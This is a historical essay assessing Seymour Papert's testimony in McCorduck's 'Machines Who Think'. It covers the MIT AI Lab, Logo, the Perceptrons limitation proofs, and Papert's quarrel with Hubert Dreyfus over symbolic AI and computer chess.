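# What Seymour Papert told Pamela McCorduck for "Machines Who Think" (1979)

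## Papert, McCorduck and the interviews as a historical source

*Machines Who Think* is a history of artificial intelligence (AI) by the American writer Pamela McCorduck, which W. H. Freeman published in 1979. She based it on long recorded interviews with the field's founders, nearly all of them in middle age and still at work. One of them was Seymour Papert, who ran the AI Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Marvin Minsky. He had taken part in two of the field's early quarrels, one over neural networks and one with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and both were still fairly recent when McCorduck interviewed him.

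Papert was born in Pretoria in 1928 and earned doctorates in mathematics at the University of the Witwatersrand and Cambridge. From 1958 to 1963 he worked in Geneva with Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children come to understand the world. According to *SUNDAY INTERVIEW — Seymour Papert* (Evenson, 1997), he had expected to spend his life in South Africa, fighting apartheid and earning his living as an academic, but the computers he found at MIT in 1963 changed his mind. At MIT he wrote *Perceptrons* with Minsky and helped create Logo, a programming language for children. He also held a chair in education from 1974, so by the time McCorduck interviewed him, he was as much a theorist of children's learning as an AI researcher.

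McCorduck (1940–2021) was a writer, not a scientist. Her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019), describes how she came to the field indirectly. As a student at Berkeley she worked on *Computers and Thought*, the first collection of AI papers, and then spent two years at Stanford working for one of its editors, Edward Feigenbaum. She went on to study writing at Columbia, published two novels and taught English at the University of Pittsburgh. Her husband, Joseph Traub, became head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in 1971, which put her in daily reach of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who are usually counted with Minsky and John McCarthy as AI's four founding fathers. She had no such history with Papert, but she knew Simon well enough to lure him in for sherry on his walk home from campus, a story that *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued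 Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021) repeats.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and the state of the art in 1975

Much of what Papert had to say concerned a choice between two ways of building an intelligent machine.

In symbolic AI, programmers write knowledge down as statements, such as "block A is on block B", and rules for what may follow from them. The program solves a problem by searching for a chain of steps from the starting position to the goal. The number of possible chains grows very fast, so the programmer adds heuristics, which are rules of thumb for which paths to ignore. The Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw got running in 1956, proved theorems in formal logic this way. It searched only the likelier paths to a proof and stored what it had proved for use in later problems.

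A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives and sends its own signal if the total is large enough. The connections between units differ in strength. To train the network, people show it examples and adjust these strengths when its answer is wrong. Whatever the network learns is spread across the strengths rather than written down as statements or rules.

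Simon told McCorduck that his own group was going from A to B and the network builders from Z to Y, and that he didn't mind their trying. Papert's later account in *One AI or Many?*, which the Daily Papert reprints, was less relaxed. He told the history as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, who fall out when a rich suitor from the Defense Department appears. He cast himself and Minsky as followers of the artificial sister, who built her models from computer programs.

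By the mid-1970s the artificial sister had most of the results. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, lists programs that played chess and solved calculus problems, early robot arms, and DENDRAL, a Stanford program that interpreted chemists' measurements of unknown molecules. Many other programs worked in "toy" worlds, such as a table with blocks on it, where the programmer could state everything relevant in advance. Skinner remarks that solving tiny problems was then an enormous achievement, which seems about right. The programs were weak outside their narrow tasks, and sometimes within them. Soon after arriving in Pittsburgh, Traub, who had captained his high school's chess team, played the best chess program of the day, which came from MIT, and checkmated it in six or seven moves.

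The mood around the field was also worse than its results justified. Skinner describes how the end of the Vietnam War called defence research spending and AI funding into question, while critics inside and outside the universities attacked the whole idea of AI. A laboratory director talking to a historian in 1975 therefore had reasons to present the work favourably.

### The interviews and their dates

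SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016), an entry in a shared catalogue of archival collections, lists thirty-six interviewees for the project, including Papert, and dates the interviews to 1974 and 1975. Besides the founders' circle, the interviewees include British researchers such as Max Clowes and I. J. Good, and two of the field's best-known critics, Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, the early neural network that Minsky and Papert analysed in their book, is not among them. He had died in 1971, so McCorduck could get Papert's side of that story first-hand but not Rosenblatt's.

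According to SNAC, a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities funded the interviews. McCorduck writes in her memoir that the Endowment turned her down at once, and that the money came from someone at MIT who wished to stay anonymous. After publication she learned that the donor was Edward Fredkin, whose private foundation paid for unusual projects. Her account is detailed and first-hand, and she had no obvious reason to invent a refusal, so it is probably more reliable than SNAC's, though checking the grant papers would be better still. The difference matters a little for Papert because, if McCorduck is right, someone from his own institution, who was also one of the thirty-six interviewees, paid for the interviews. She didn't know Fredkin's name while she was writing, which limits how far the gift could have influenced her, but she did know that the donor was at MIT.

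Papert's part in the interviews is hard to date. McCorduck writes that she began her series of interviews around Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 1975, with Minsky among the first. But the historian Philip Mirowski, who worked through the transcripts, cites a Minsky interview dated 12 October 1974. Perhaps she met Minsky once in the autumn and started the regular visits in the spring, or perhaps she misremembered. Her dates are inconsistent elsewhere too. She connects the origin of the book with an emergency landing that McCarthy made in Alaska, which her memoir places in the summer of 1973 and her foreword to the second edition places in the early summer of 1974. Where a date typed on a transcript disagrees with a memory more than forty years old, the transcript should be preferred.

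SNAC gives neither a date nor a number of sessions for Papert. McCorduck most likely interviewed him between the autumn of 1974 and the end of 1975. She recalls going to Cambridge often "to interview them all", and lists Papert second, after Minsky, which would fit either one long conversation with him or several. Her journal for 10 February 1977 records a dinner at Minsky's house that Papert helped to cook. A few days earlier she had spent most of a day there with Minsky, talking about AI and the music he was composing. She was therefore meeting Papert socially by the time she was turning the transcripts into a book, which could have helped her understand what he had told her but also made her less critical of it.

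### Papert in the book and in the archive

*Machines Who Think* has no chapter on Papert. McCorduck's short chapter summaries in the Freeman edition's table of contents show his subjects spread over three of the book's five parts. The perceptron appears in chapter 4, "Meat Machines" (from page 70), which deals with attempts to link brains and machines. Chapter 9 (from page 180) is about Dreyfus. The MIT education laboratory, where Papert and his colleagues developed Logo, appears in chapter 12, on applied AI (from page 272). By contrast, the whole of chapter 6 is about Newell, Shaw and Simon.

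The order of McCorduck's book is an interpretation. She placed the perceptron in Part I, "Beginnings", ahead of the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which opens "The Turning Point", although Rosenblatt's work came after Dartmouth. A reader who goes straight through meets neural networks as a precursor to AI proper, when they were a rival that competed with it through the 1960s. Papert would have had little reason to object to that arrangement.

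These page numbers apply only to the Freeman edition. A K Peters published a second edition in 2004 with a new foreword, two timelines and a 30,000-word afterword. *Pamela McCorduck* (dusan, 2016), a page on the website Monoskop, lists the second edition at 565 pages plus front matter and the original at 375. A citation such as "McCorduck, p. 180" therefore needs to name the edition, and the afterword should be treated as a source from the 2000s, even if it recalls the 1970s.

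A reader without access to the archive has only the words of Papert's that McCorduck chose to print and any sentences that later historians have copied from the transcripts. The full record is in the McCorduck Collection at Carnegie Mellon. Aupperlee reports that McCorduck gave the transcripts and her research materials to the collection in 1978. On her page about the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck adds that the collection also holds tapes and working drafts of the manuscript. Researchers could hear on the tapes how Papert said something, and the drafts might include material that McCorduck meant to use and then dropped.

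### How far to trust the testimony

On that page McCorduck calls the scientists' explanations of their work "spontaneous, provisional, and often full of glorious fun", which is a fair description of what interviews are good for. They can record what a published proof leaves out, such as why its authors wanted to prove it, whom they were annoyed with and how confident they felt. The early date also helps, because Papert kept talking about these years for decades and his later accounts reflect later disappointments. MIT News' *Papert misses 'Big Ideas' from early days of artificial intelligence* reports him complaining in 2002 that AI, the study of child development and computing for children had all started on a "galactic scale" and then shrunk into triviality. In 1975 he was still working on all three.

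The interviews are much weaker as evidence of what happened and when. The best-known line in McCorduck's book is Simon's announcement to a class in January 1956 that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. She heard it from Feigenbaum, who was one of the students. When she repeated it to Simon, he laughed and asked, "Did I say that?" The story may well be true, but Simon couldn't confirm it, and Papert's recollections of the 1960s deserve the same caution. Papert's laboratory didn't keep careful track of who did what first, either. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a preface to the laboratory's early memos, Minsky admits that its members were unscholarly as a strategy. They assumed that whatever they did was probably new and saw little need to review the literature. Minsky warned readers not to treat his hasty remarks in the preface as history.

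McCorduck could not correct for much of this. She writes that she couldn't judge the scientific importance of the work, that she shared the optimism of the people doing it, and that she easily gave them the benefit of the doubt. Feigenbaum had advised her at the start to follow the genealogy of ideas and the personalities, and not to go too far into detailed analysis. The advice was sensible for a novelist, but it also meant that she would probably print Papert's technical claims without challenging them much.

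Mirowski, a historian of economics at the University of Notre Dame, questioned McCorduck's selection of material in a 2003 review for *AI Magazine*. He considered the book the most successful history of AI for a general audience and the model for most later ones. But he found it dominated by Simon's point of view, citing the central place it gives to symbol processing, its disdain for philosophers and its choice of Dartmouth as the pivotal event. He argued that McCorduck's closeness to the computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon had influenced the book more than she disclosed.

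Mirowski's best evidence is something Shaw told McCorduck that she left out. She frames the whole story as an ancient human wish to make artificial minds, but Shaw rejected that frame when she interviewed him in June 1975. He had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics that grew out of the Second World War. McCorduck did not follow this up, and according to Mirowski the book mentions operations research only twice, in passing.

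Mirowski was arguing that AI split off from operations research, and Shaw's remark suits that thesis very well, but one remark from one transcript doesn't establish it. More relevant to Papert, the remark shows that an interviewee could contradict McCorduck's main theme without readers of her book learning of it.

McCorduck never claimed to be complete. Her subtitle is *A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*, and Mirowski himself grants that she admitted to writing an impressionistic account. Forty years later the memoir set out her friendships in full, including her suspicion that the Carnegie Mellon group agreed to cooperate partly so that she would stay busy and not draw her husband away from Pittsburgh. "Personal" is a reasonable answer to anyone who expected a neutral survey. It doesn't restore what she cut. (Her page on the second edition quotes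 Mirowski's review too, but only the praise.)

Mirowski sees Simon's influence most plainly in the priority of symbols and the impatience with philosophers, the two subjects on which Papert also had the most at stake. He and Simon were broadly allies on both, so McCorduck had little reason to leave out remarks by Papert that agreed with Simon's outlook. Any doubts Papert expressed about symbolic AI, or concessions he made to Rosenblatt or Dreyfus, would have fitted her story less well, so he may have made some on tape even where the book contains none.

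## The MIT laboratory and the perceptron work: memory beside proof

McCorduck's memoir has a chapter on the MIT group that quotes Minsky freely but never quotes Papert. *One AI or Many?* (1988) contains Papert's own memories of joining Minsky. By his account, they met at a conference where both presented papers on what perceptron-like machines could do, and the two papers overlapped to an unlikely degree.

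Papert and Minsky, who became famous as opponents of neural networks, had both started out working on them. Papert had good reason to stress this in 1988, when people were accusing him of trying to kill the field, but other evidence supports it. McCorduck notes that Minsky's doctoral dissertation was a mathematical model of certain neural functions in the brain. In *My work with Seymour Papert on neural networks*, Minsky recalled that some kinds of network turned out to learn "all sorts of interesting and useful things".

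### The laboratory and the turtle

Papert arrived at MIT just as Minsky's group was becoming well funded. According to Skinner, Minsky and McCarthy asked in 1960 for an office, a keypunch and two programmers, and the dean, Jerome Wiesner, lent them six graduate students instead. Then the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began to pay for Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer and also supported the AI work. The project received three million dollars a year, and Minsky couldn't recall ever writing a proposal for the money. Around 1970 he and Papert took the AI researchers out of Project MAC and founded the AI Laboratory. They gave up its formal administration about two years later, but both remained central to it.

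Undergraduates and dropouts did much of the programming. Minsky had befriended some of them through MIT's model railway club, whose members built elaborate switching systems for fun. They worked by trying something, watching it run and improving it. Richard Stallman, one of the laboratory's best-known programmers, later wrote that his text editor Emacs existed because he had felt free to make small improvements without knowing where they would lead. Minsky told McCorduck that he was less a teacher than a gardener, who let the plants grow and did some weeding. Newell and Simon complained that their MIT colleagues had plenty of theory and too little experimental evidence for it.

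In the mid-1970s McCorduck spent several hours watching eight- and nine-year-olds from the Boston area program the Logo turtle, a small robot that Minsky and Papert had developed together. A child typed commands such as FORWARD 100 and RIGHT 90, and the turtle rolled ahead or turned on the spot. Giving those two commands four times took it round a square. To make an equilateral triangle, a child had to discover that the turtle must turn 120 degrees at each corner. Turning 60 degrees, the angle inside the triangle, sends it round a hexagon. McCorduck remembered the children's faces as "radiant with mastery". Minsky was equally enthusiastic in *Seymour Papert goes in a different direction*, where he recalled learners who could build complicated programs after a few hours.

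Both observers were sympathetic, and neither measured anything. They could see in a few hours that children enjoyed programming a robot and could do it, but not whether the children went on to reason better, or to learn more geometry than they would have in an ordinary class.

In her summary of the chapter on applied AI, McCorduck writes that the education laboratory applied AI's principles "in a different way" from DENDRAL. The difference is presumably in who does the explaining. DENDRAL's programmers wrote down what chemists knew so that a machine could do part of a chemist's job. In the Logo laboratory, a child had to spell out a procedure exactly enough for a machine to follow, and could see from the turtle's path where the procedure was wrong. Papert's 1988 essay suggests that he would count this as AI because he wanted the field to become a method for thinking about ways of knowing.

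### Rosenblatt's machine

*Perceptrons* was very different from the laboratory's usual tinkering. Its subject was the perceptron, invented by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory whose work the Office of Naval Research paid for. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed people from both camps in 1989, reconstructs the machine's public debut in his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). He recounts that Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704 computer at a press event in Washington in July 1958. The computer received pictures of squares placed at random on the left or right of a field and learned to tell left from right. It was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious of their own existence.

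Olazaran points out that the demonstration required little of the machine. It grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it could separate left from right without recognizing shapes. If the pictures had been triangles and squares scattered over both sides, it could not have told the two shapes apart.

Minsky and Papert wanted to replace arguments about such demonstrations with proofs. Papert recalled that he and Minsky knew perceptrons extremely well and should have been good at guessing their limits, yet they sometimes took years to prove an intuition or find the flaw in it. They started the work soon after Papert reached MIT in 1963 and published it in 1969.

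### What the book proved

The machine that Minsky and Papert analysed takes as input a grid of points, each on or off. It applies many small tests to the grid, each of which examines some of the points and returns 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the tests.

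The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any one of its tests examines. The order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. Minsky and Papert cared about order because the appeal of the perceptron was that it combined many simple, local observations. If one test has to examine the whole picture, that test handles the hard part of the task and the machine gains nothing from the others.

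The smallest interesting case has two points, x1 and x2, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off. Suppose each test looks at one point only, so the machine fires when w1x1 + w2x2 is greater than t. The task is to fire when exactly one point is on. This puts four conditions on the weights:

- Neither point is on, so the machine must stay silent: 0 ≤ t.
- Only x1 is on, so it must fire: w1 > t.
- Only x2 is on, so it must fire: w2 > t.
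- Both are on, so it must stay silent: w1 + w2 ≤ t.

Adding the middle two conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, however long the training. The problem can be solved by adding a test that examines both points and returns 1 only when both are on. The machine can then compute x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 and fire when the result is greater than zero. So the task has order 2, which is also the number of points.

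Minsky and Papert showed that the same thing happens at every size. The general task, called parity, is to decide whether the number of points that are on is odd. They proved that its order is exactly n for a grid of n points.

Their proof turns the perceptron into a polynomial. First, they showed that one can rewrite any perceptron, without raising its order, so that each test checks only whether every point in some set is on. Parity depends only on how many points are on, not on where they are. A perceptron that computes parity therefore still does so after any shuffle of the points, and averaging its weights over all shuffles gives another perceptron that computes parity. In the averaged perceptron, all tests on sets of the same size have the same weight, so its total depends only on m, the number of points that are on. If no test covers more than k points, that total is a polynomial in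 m of degree at most k.

As m runs from 0 to n, the polynomial must be above the threshold at every odd number and at or below it at every even number, so it must cross a level just above the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k is at least n. On a 20-by-20 grid, at least one "small" test must therefore examine all 400 points.

Perceptrons have similar trouble with connectedness, the task of deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. No fixed order is enough for grids of every size. One proof, by the computer scientist David Huffman, uses figures built from switch-like parts so that whether a figure is connected depends on a parity. A perceptron that could judge connectedness at low order could then be adapted to judge parity at low order, which is impossible.

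The book also contains results in the perceptron's favour. Papert mentions that a small one can easily distinguish triangles from squares, which seems to contradict Olazaran's remark about the 1958 machine. The results probably differ because Minsky and Papert could choose tests that suited the task, while Rosenblatt wired his machine largely at random. A stranger result is that perceptrons of fixed order can compute the Euler number, which is the number of pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. But of the questions whose answers stay the same when a figure is stretched or bent, these perceptrons can answer only those that depend on the Euler number alone. A solid disc has Euler number 1, and so does a disc together with a separate ring (two pieces, one hole), so on such questions they must give the same answer for both figures.

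None of this limits what networks with more layers can compute. For the two-point task, one unit can fire when x1 is on and x2 is off (weights 1 and −1, threshold 0), another can fire in the opposite case, and a third can fire if either of them does. Minsky and Papert knew this, and noted in the book that one could build a universal computer out of threshold units.

Multilayer perceptrons were difficult to train. Rosenblatt and his colleagues had shown by 1960 that if some set of weights lets a single-layer perceptron do a task, training will find one after a finite number of corrections. Their rule works because only one layer of weights can be at fault. Training units in the middle also requires determining which of them caused a wrong answer, and in 1969 the field had no good general method for that. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about whether anyone would find one, but their intuitive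 judgment was that the extension to many layers was "sterile". They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment.

### Papert's account before and after the revival

McCorduck interviewed Papert about a decade before neural networks became popular again. Symbolic AI then had most of the money and results, so he had little need to defend the book. By 1988 he did need to defend it, because David Rumelhart and James McClelland had published *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986. *Parallel Distributed Processing* presented the new networks and described Minsky and Papert's pessimism about many-layered machines as misplaced. Papert responded in the 1988 essay, and anything he conceded there should not be used to interpret the interviews.

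Papert conceded that there had been "some hostility" in the energy behind the research, and that *Perceptrons* had been misleading in suggesting that one-layer networks were the heart of the whole approach. He also conceded that he and Minsky had been driven partly by seeing money and effort go into practical applications of perceptrons that they thought would fail. He said they had acknowledged this motive in the book.

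The concession about money is the most credible because it did him no good, but it looks less innocent beside the funding figures. Project MAC had three million dollars a year, and Skinner notes that the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's sponsor, had also supported Minsky's group. Papert was objecting to money a competitor received from a funder they had shared.

Still, he insisted that most of the motive was intellectual. People kept arguing about whether neural networks were any good, and he and Minsky wanted to ask which tasks they were good for. His example was a network from the 1986 collection that had learned the two-point task described above. It needed 2,232 presentations, or 558 rounds of the four cases. Papert thought it more useful to ask why this task took that many than to be impressed that the network learned at all or unimpressed that it took so long. He noted that learning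 to say "yes" to either of the two cases alone is much easier than learning both in the same network, and that in some situations a combined task can be harder than its parts by an arbitrarily large factor.

This defends the theorems well, but not the opinions that came with them. Papert blamed the culture of AI for the book's reputation. He argued that people in the field wanted universal verdicts on kinds of machine, and so took a study of particular tasks as proof that neural networks were bad in general, although more than half of the book was about what perceptrons could do. Yet he and Minsky gave a general verdict themselves in a 1971 progress report for Project MAC, which funding agencies would read. They wrote that almost nothing was known about machines with a middle layer of perceptron units, and that they believed such machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron.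 They labelled this as a belief, but it was their own, stated a few years before the interviews, and not something the culture of AI had attributed to them.

Minsky was more cheerful about the book's effect, and joked to McCorduck that he and Papert hadn't left enough easy problems for graduate students. He may have been partly right, since a field whose remaining problems are too hard for a dissertation will lose people even if nobody condemns it.

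### Did the book kill the field?

Olazaran's evidence indicates that much of the money had moved to symbolic AI before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. This doesn't fit very well with the popular story, in which Rosenblatt made wild claims, Minsky and Papert refuted them, and the money then moved to symbolic AI until the 1980s. ARPA set up a few favoured centres for symbolic AI in the early 1960s, and Olazaran cites an estimate that the agency provided about three-quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Those centres also had the computers, while the neural network group at Stanford Research Institute had none for simulations until 1964, late in its project. The group then turned to building Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic AI.

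Opinion had also turned against neural networks early. *Computers and Thought*, the 1963 collection that McCorduck helped with as a student, left them out. Its editors explained that progress was "barely discernible". McCorduck's first close contact with AI was therefore with a book whose editors had already decided against Rosenblatt's approach.

The case against Rosenblatt for overselling is also weaker than it looks. He complained that the popular press had handled the first announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and Olazaran found that he often acknowledged his machine's limits in his scientific work. But Rosenblatt also wrote that it was capable of original ideas, so the press was not solely responsible for the exaggeration. Marshall Yovits, who had managed the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that many people at MIT thought Rosenblatt mainly wanted publicity and disparaged everything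 he did. Yovits said the Navy was the one that needed publicity, to justify spending public money. He was defending his own decisions, but government agencies do seek publicity for that reason. Symbolic AI had similar trouble with the press. In 1970 *Life* quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and he denied having said it.

The book may still have done harm. Minsky and Papert began the study in the early 1960s, so their arguments could have influenced people well before 1969. Olazaran argues that they set out to settle the controversy, and that the success of symbolic AI made their criticism more decisive because funders now had an alternative to support. His more general theory, that a scientific controversy never ends simply because one side is technically superior, seems too strong for this case, since the parity theorem is true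 regardless of who gets funding. But the step from "perceptrons of low order can't do this" to "neural networks are a dead end" was open to dispute, and his approach works well there.

Network researchers did dispute it. H. D. Block, reviewing the book in 1970, called its title seriously misleading because Minsky and Papert had studied a severely limited class of machines from a viewpoint alien to Rosenblatt's. Bernard Widrow, who had built early networks at Stanford, considered the proofs pretty much irrelevant because they came a decade after the machine they dealt with. Minsky and Papert replied in the expanded edition of 1988 that research had slowed for internal reasons: nobody had found a better learning method than Rosenblatt's, and perceptrons couldn't represent the knowledge that some problems need. The first reason is hard to deny. The book probably contributed to the decline without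 being its only cause, less by driving out established researchers than by discouraging new ones from looking for a better learning method.

Papert was still sceptical in 1988, when he warned that networks scale very badly and that the new demonstrations were all toy problems. By then Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues had shown that backpropagation could train a network's middle layers. The method works backwards from the error in the network's answer to correct the weights in every layer. As McCorduck recounts, much greater computing power later allowed networks trained this way to do far better than older techniques at image recognition, and the extension to multilayer networks, which Minsky and Papert had expected to be sterile, became the basis of deep learning.

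## The dispute with Dreyfus: testimony beside the documents

Papert and Hubert Dreyfus quarreled over symbolic AI, the approach that Papert and Minsky had preferred to neural networks. Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired him for the summer of 1965 to write what Armer expected to be an impartial review of AI. Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Armer delayed the paper but eventually published it, and it sold very well.

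### Dreyfus's case

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition kept succeeding quickly with easy cases and then meeting difficulties they hadn't expected. Translation was his clearest example. Dreyfus (1972) wrote in *What Computers Can't Do* that five government agencies had spent about $20 million on it in ten years, and that a 1966 government report then found no immediate prospect of a useful system.

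Dreyfus's explanation was that programs lacked the human abilities to keep many facts at the edge of awareness without listing them, tolerate ambiguity, and tell what is essential from what isn't. In the RAND paper he divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that digital computers could manage only two. He placed checkers in one of those two and chess outside them. In a 1967 article, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", he added that people use a vague expectation of a whole to make sense of its parts, while a computer has to start from definite data and strict rules.

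Dreyfus made the argument most fully in his 1972 book. He drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, to argue that people's bodies, needs and purposes organize what they notice. A chess master sees at once that one area of the board is promising or threatening, and only then counts out moves. To make a computer do the same, a programmer must list the facts about the position and then add rules for picking out the relevant ones. Dreyfus concluded that this human way of being in a situation was impossible to program "using presently conceivable techniques". His argument was directed at digital computers, and he allowed that an artificial nervous system with a body might be intelligent.

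### Papert in McCorduck's account

In McCorduck's chapter on the quarrel, Papert complains that a third of the RAND paper was gossip and that Dreyfus had deliberately taken every quotation out of context. Later writers who cite the passage don't say whether Papert told McCorduck this or had said it in the 1960s, so it may not be interview testimony.

Either way, Papert was more careful in writing. His internal MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), showed that Dreyfus had cut quotations from two pioneers of cybernetics, Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby, in ways that changed their meaning. For example, Dreyfus quoted Wiener's praise of chess programs but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that they also made absurd mistakes. But Papert accepted many of the other quotations and objected only to what Dreyfus inferred from them. He also allowed that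 Dreyfus might have misunderstood his sources rather than misused them on purpose. Papert's own evidence therefore does not support the words "every" and "deliberately".

Papert's anger is easier to document than his words to McCorduck. About a year after the RAND paper came out, RAND held a meeting of computer scientists to discuss it and other topics. J. C. R. Licklider, then at IBM, tried to defend Dreyfus's conclusion that researchers should work on cooperation between people and machines. Dreyfus quotes Papert's reply from the transcript: "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good." Papert added that it was unprincipled to agree with even one of Dreyfus's conclusions. His reaction is hard to defend, since Dreyfus's suggestion was fairly harmless.

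McCorduck called her chapter "L'Affaire Dreyfus" and put it in the part of the book named "Resistance". Her summary of the chapter introduces Dreyfus as AI's bitterest critic and as a committed mind that finds only what it expects to find. She says the same of scientists with the opposite commitment. She is fair to both sides about bias, but the one event she singles out is his loss at chess to a computer that "walloped" him. She also thought he had brought some of his isolation on himself. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes her verdict that his derisiveness had "estranged anyone he might have enlightened".

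Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA at MIT, blamed his colleagues more. He disagreed with Dreyfus but found their behaviour childish, and recalled that it was "not the way to treat a human being". He made a point of eating lunch with Dreyfus where others could see them. Dreyfus also remembered that his AI colleagues didn't dare to join him for lunch. Weizenbaum is the better witness because he had no stake in defending Dreyfus's theory.

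Dreyfus's relations with Papert can't have been entirely broken, though. In the acknowledgments to his 1972 book, he lists Papert among the readers without whose help the book would have appeared sooner and been "easier to dismiss".

### The 1968 memo

Papert's memo is marked "DRAFT — not for distribution". The surviving text breaks off in the third chapter, and the contents page lists appendices as "to come". Perhaps few people outside MIT knew of it. In November 1973 a correspondent at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1973) was still complaining that AI workers seemed "unable or unwilling" to mount a defence against Dreyfus.

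Papert insisted that he wasn't debating whether machines would ever think. He objected that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, which his "maiden Aunt Agatha" believed just as firmly. He distinguished three theses in the papers and answered each.

Dreyfus argued that there is a limit in principle to what computers can do. People can respond to an indefinite number of situations, while a computer has a finite number of states, so a person will sometimes do better. In his example of betting on horses, a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner, and there are always more such facts. A machine that leaves some of them out to finish its calculation will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any human bettor leaves facts out too, and will sometimes do worse than another human, or even than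 an unintelligent machine. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus had to mean an intelligence that never misses anything when he set out to prove that machines can't be intelligent, but ordinary intelligence when he criticized actual research.

Dreyfus claimed that AI had stagnated. Papert asked how he measured progress, and pointed out that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early work. Dreyfus had also complained that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. Papert said the delay came from an electronic eye that the researchers had chosen because it was easy to program, and that they cut the time tenfold while the article was in press. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes but a later metallurgist could make a major contribution without being able to do either. The comparison explains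 how a maturing field might look stagnant to an outsider, but it doesn't establish that AI was maturing, since a field that really was stuck could also break up into technical specialties.

Papert objected to Dreyfus's claim that the limit of what computers can do is close to what they have already done. He said that Dreyfus treated ability as a yes-or-no matter, ignored the size of the computers and mistakes in the programs, and concluded that a problem had no solution if one method failed. Papert called this the "unthinkable fallacy", which means declaring a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out.

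Dreyfus had written that each word in a sentence gets its meaning partly from the others, so a computer would have to work out every word before it could work out any. Papert answered with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone determines x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. The example disproves the claim that mutual dependence always makes a problem unsolvable, but it doesn't address the hard part, which was how to write the equations for a sentence.

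Papert also rejected introspection as evidence about machines. Dreyfus had asked how a determinate process could give rise to an experience of indeterminacy. Papert wrote that one could just as well ask how small events in the brain give rise to an experience of largeness or blueness. When people look at a clear sky, they see no trace of the separate cells in their retinas. How thinking feels therefore reveals little about the mechanism in the brain, and even less about what other mechanisms could achieve the same result. This argument seems right, and it removes much of the support for Dreyfus's claim that human thought can't consist of discrete steps.

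### Chess against checkers

Papert's main test of Dreyfus's reasoning was the difference between checkers and chess. A program that looks ahead considers each legal move, each reply, and so on. If a player has b moves to choose from on average, a program looking n moves ahead must examine bⁿ sequences. Papert took 7 as a plausible value of b for checkers and 30 for chess.

Dreyfus had written that in checkers one could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". With seven choices each time, that is 7²⁰, or about 80 million billion sequences. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need about 2,500 years to choose a single move. Papert made the calculation easier for Dreyfus by assuming only five choices, and even then one move would take about three years. (He overreached when he added that three choices would also be enough to show the impossibility.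 At the same speed, 3²⁰ sequences take about an hour.)

The effort that gets a program ten moves ahead in checkers gets it between five and six moves ahead in chess. This is a difference of degree, but Dreyfus needed a difference in kind to put chess beyond the reach of digital computers. He suggested that checkers programs could do without heuristics for discarding unpromising moves. Papert replied that the best checkers program, written by Arthur Samuel, could still lose, so nobody knew whether discarding moves would improve it. A chess program could also examine every legal move for the first few levels before discarding any. Searching to the end of the game would give perfect play in either game, but no real computer could do it for either.

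Papert wins this argument. Dreyfus had written that the difference between his two areas "need not be absolute", which was sensible but made it hard for him to say where the boundary was.

### The game Dreyfus lost

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at the MIT laboratory, wrote Mac Hack, the chess program that beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus later claimed that AI workers had produced it because his exposé embarrassed them. But in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt said he wrote it because he had come across printouts from a match between an American and a Soviet program, was horrified by the play and thought he could do better.

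Papert wrote that he had arranged the game with Dreyfus. Greenblatt recalled that another member of the laboratory, Gerald Sussman, brought Dreyfus over for a friendly game. Papert wrote his account within about a year of the game and Greenblatt gave his almost forty years later, so Papert's is probably more reliable, though Papert and Sussman could both have helped arrange it. The Chessgames database lists the game under *Hubert Dreyfus* as a 37-move loss for Dreyfus in 1967 that began with the Giuoco Piano, a common opening.

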